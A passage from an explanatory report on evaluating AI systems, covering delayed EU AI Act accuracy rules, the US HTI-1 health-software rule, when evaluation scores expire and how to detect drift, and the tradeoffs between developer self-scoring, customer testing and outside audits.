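- its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy figures, and the metrics used to calculate them, in the instructions.

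Neither article applies yet. Both would have covered many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment also simplifies documentation duties for smaller firms, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

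One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's briefing on the timetable, *AI Act*, reports that by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on how companies manage quality. Without agreed methods of measurement, two providers could both report "accuracy" and mean different things.

The articles will also leave many users without a report. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security, so a nonproliferation analyst at an intelligence agency might get no report. A deployer may receive good instructions and never show them to the staff who use the system. Under the 2024 text, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance.

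The United States has had a narrower rule for health care. A 2024 federal regulation, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified health record software, such as a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 2025, developers had to give users access to 31 items of information about each tool, including its intended use, its measured performance and how often the developer updates it. For some items, such as tests on outside data, the software had to display a notice if the information was missing, which is useful because users might otherwise overlook the omission.

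In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a deregulation package. A hospital should check whether the department has adopted the proposal before relying on getting the information. It can also require the same information in its contracts, which don't depend on the rule.

### When a score goes out of date

A score applies to one version of a system, one task and one date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its Transparency Index scores on models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since released newer models, and readers can't assume the old scores apply to them.

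The cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined recorded changes only as basic version numbers and dates, so a reader could see that something had changed but not whether it affected her task.

A report should name the exact version, the settings, the task, the assessor and the date of each test. It should also list the events that require a new assessment. For a TCMM profile, these events might be:

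| Event | What to rescore |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version of the model | Every dimension, starting with performance |
| Someone changes the tools, the standing instructions or the software around the model | Performance, robustness, safety and security |
| The system gets a new task or a new group of users | Every dimension |
| Users start asking about something the test didn't cover, such as a new reactor design | Performance and bias |
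| The correct answers change, for example because scientists revise a measurement | Performance |
| The test questions appear online | Performance, with new questions |
| Someone reports a serious incident or a new kind of attack | Safety and security |
| The developer changes its privacy terms or its owner | Safety and security |
| The developer redesigns the interface or rewrites the manual | Usability and transparency |

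After a small change, the assessor can repeat part of the test and do a full assessment only if the results differ from the previous ones.

The developer of an online system can change it overnight without announcing it. An agency can watch for this with a short monthly test. Suppose the system was right 80% of the time when the assessor scored it. Each month someone asks it 100 fresh questions of the same kind, and orders a new assessment if it gets fewer than 72 right. If the system hasn't changed, the test will still give a false alarm in about 2% of months. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, a single month's test has about a 62% chance of detecting the fall. With 400 questions and a new assessment ordered below 304 right, the false alarm rate is about the same, but the chance of detecting the fall is more than 99%.

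A profile should also have an expiry date in case nobody notices any of these events. A year may be reasonable for a seismic detector that runs unchanged on the agency's own computers, but it is probably far too long for an online chatbot.

### Self-scoring, customer review and outside audit

Three parties could do the scoring, and each has different access to the system.

| | Cost | What the assessor can see | Main weakness |
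|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Lowest, since it already runs many tests | Training data, weights, logs and failed tests | It gains from a good score and may not know the customer's task |
| The customer | High for each customer, and every customer repeats the work | Its own questions, its staff and the system in daily use | It can't see inside the system and may lack experts |
| An outside auditor | High, but many customers can share one audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show, plus the auditor's own tests | It depends on the developer for access, and often for its fee |

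Customers often find the work hard. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people involved with AI in hospitals in four European countries in 2023 and 2024. Interviewees described long evaluations that used up staff time and could end with the hospital rejecting the system. Responsibility was often split between the legal, IT, purchasing and medical departments, and even people who helped buy a system had trouble explaining how the decision was made. Hospitals left doctors out of the early stages to save their time, and then got tools that didn't suit the doctors' work.

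As a customer, an agency can write test questions from its own reports and keep them secret, which neither of the others can easily do. The developer then can't train on the questions or choose the ones that suit it. If 100 such questions give a much lower score than the published figure, the agency has learned something important from perhaps a few days' work.

Outside assessment takes a lot of work even when it covers only documents. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year to complete, though it covered only 13 companies and the researchers didn't test any of the models. An auditor who tests a model may still see only its answers, because the developer controls access to the training data and the logs. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release.

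An auditor can deter false claims by checking only a random sample. Suppose a developer's report contains 40 claims, of which 4 are false. An auditor who checks 10 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If the developer doesn't know which claims will be checked, and would lose the contract over a false one, it has a strong reason to get them all right. This restores part of the economic argument, because buyers can believe claims that the seller would be afraid to invent. The deterrent is weaker against omissions, since the auditor can't sample a test that the report leaves out. Finding omissions requires the developer's full list of tests.

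An auditor who is paid by developers and depends on them for repeat business may hesitate to give them low scores. Several customers could share the fee instead, or a regulator could assign the auditor.

For most systems, the cheapest sensible arrangement is probably for the developer to score the system first and publish its evidence, and for the customer to run a small secret test on its own task. The customer can then pay for an outside audit of the claims that would do the most harm if they were false. For the nonproliferation analyst, those might be the claimed accuracy on rare reactors and the promise that nobody at the developer reads her questions. The three assessments won't always agree, partly because even honest teams read the same criteria differently. The report should give each score and name who produced it, so the analyst can see where the developer disagrees with the others.
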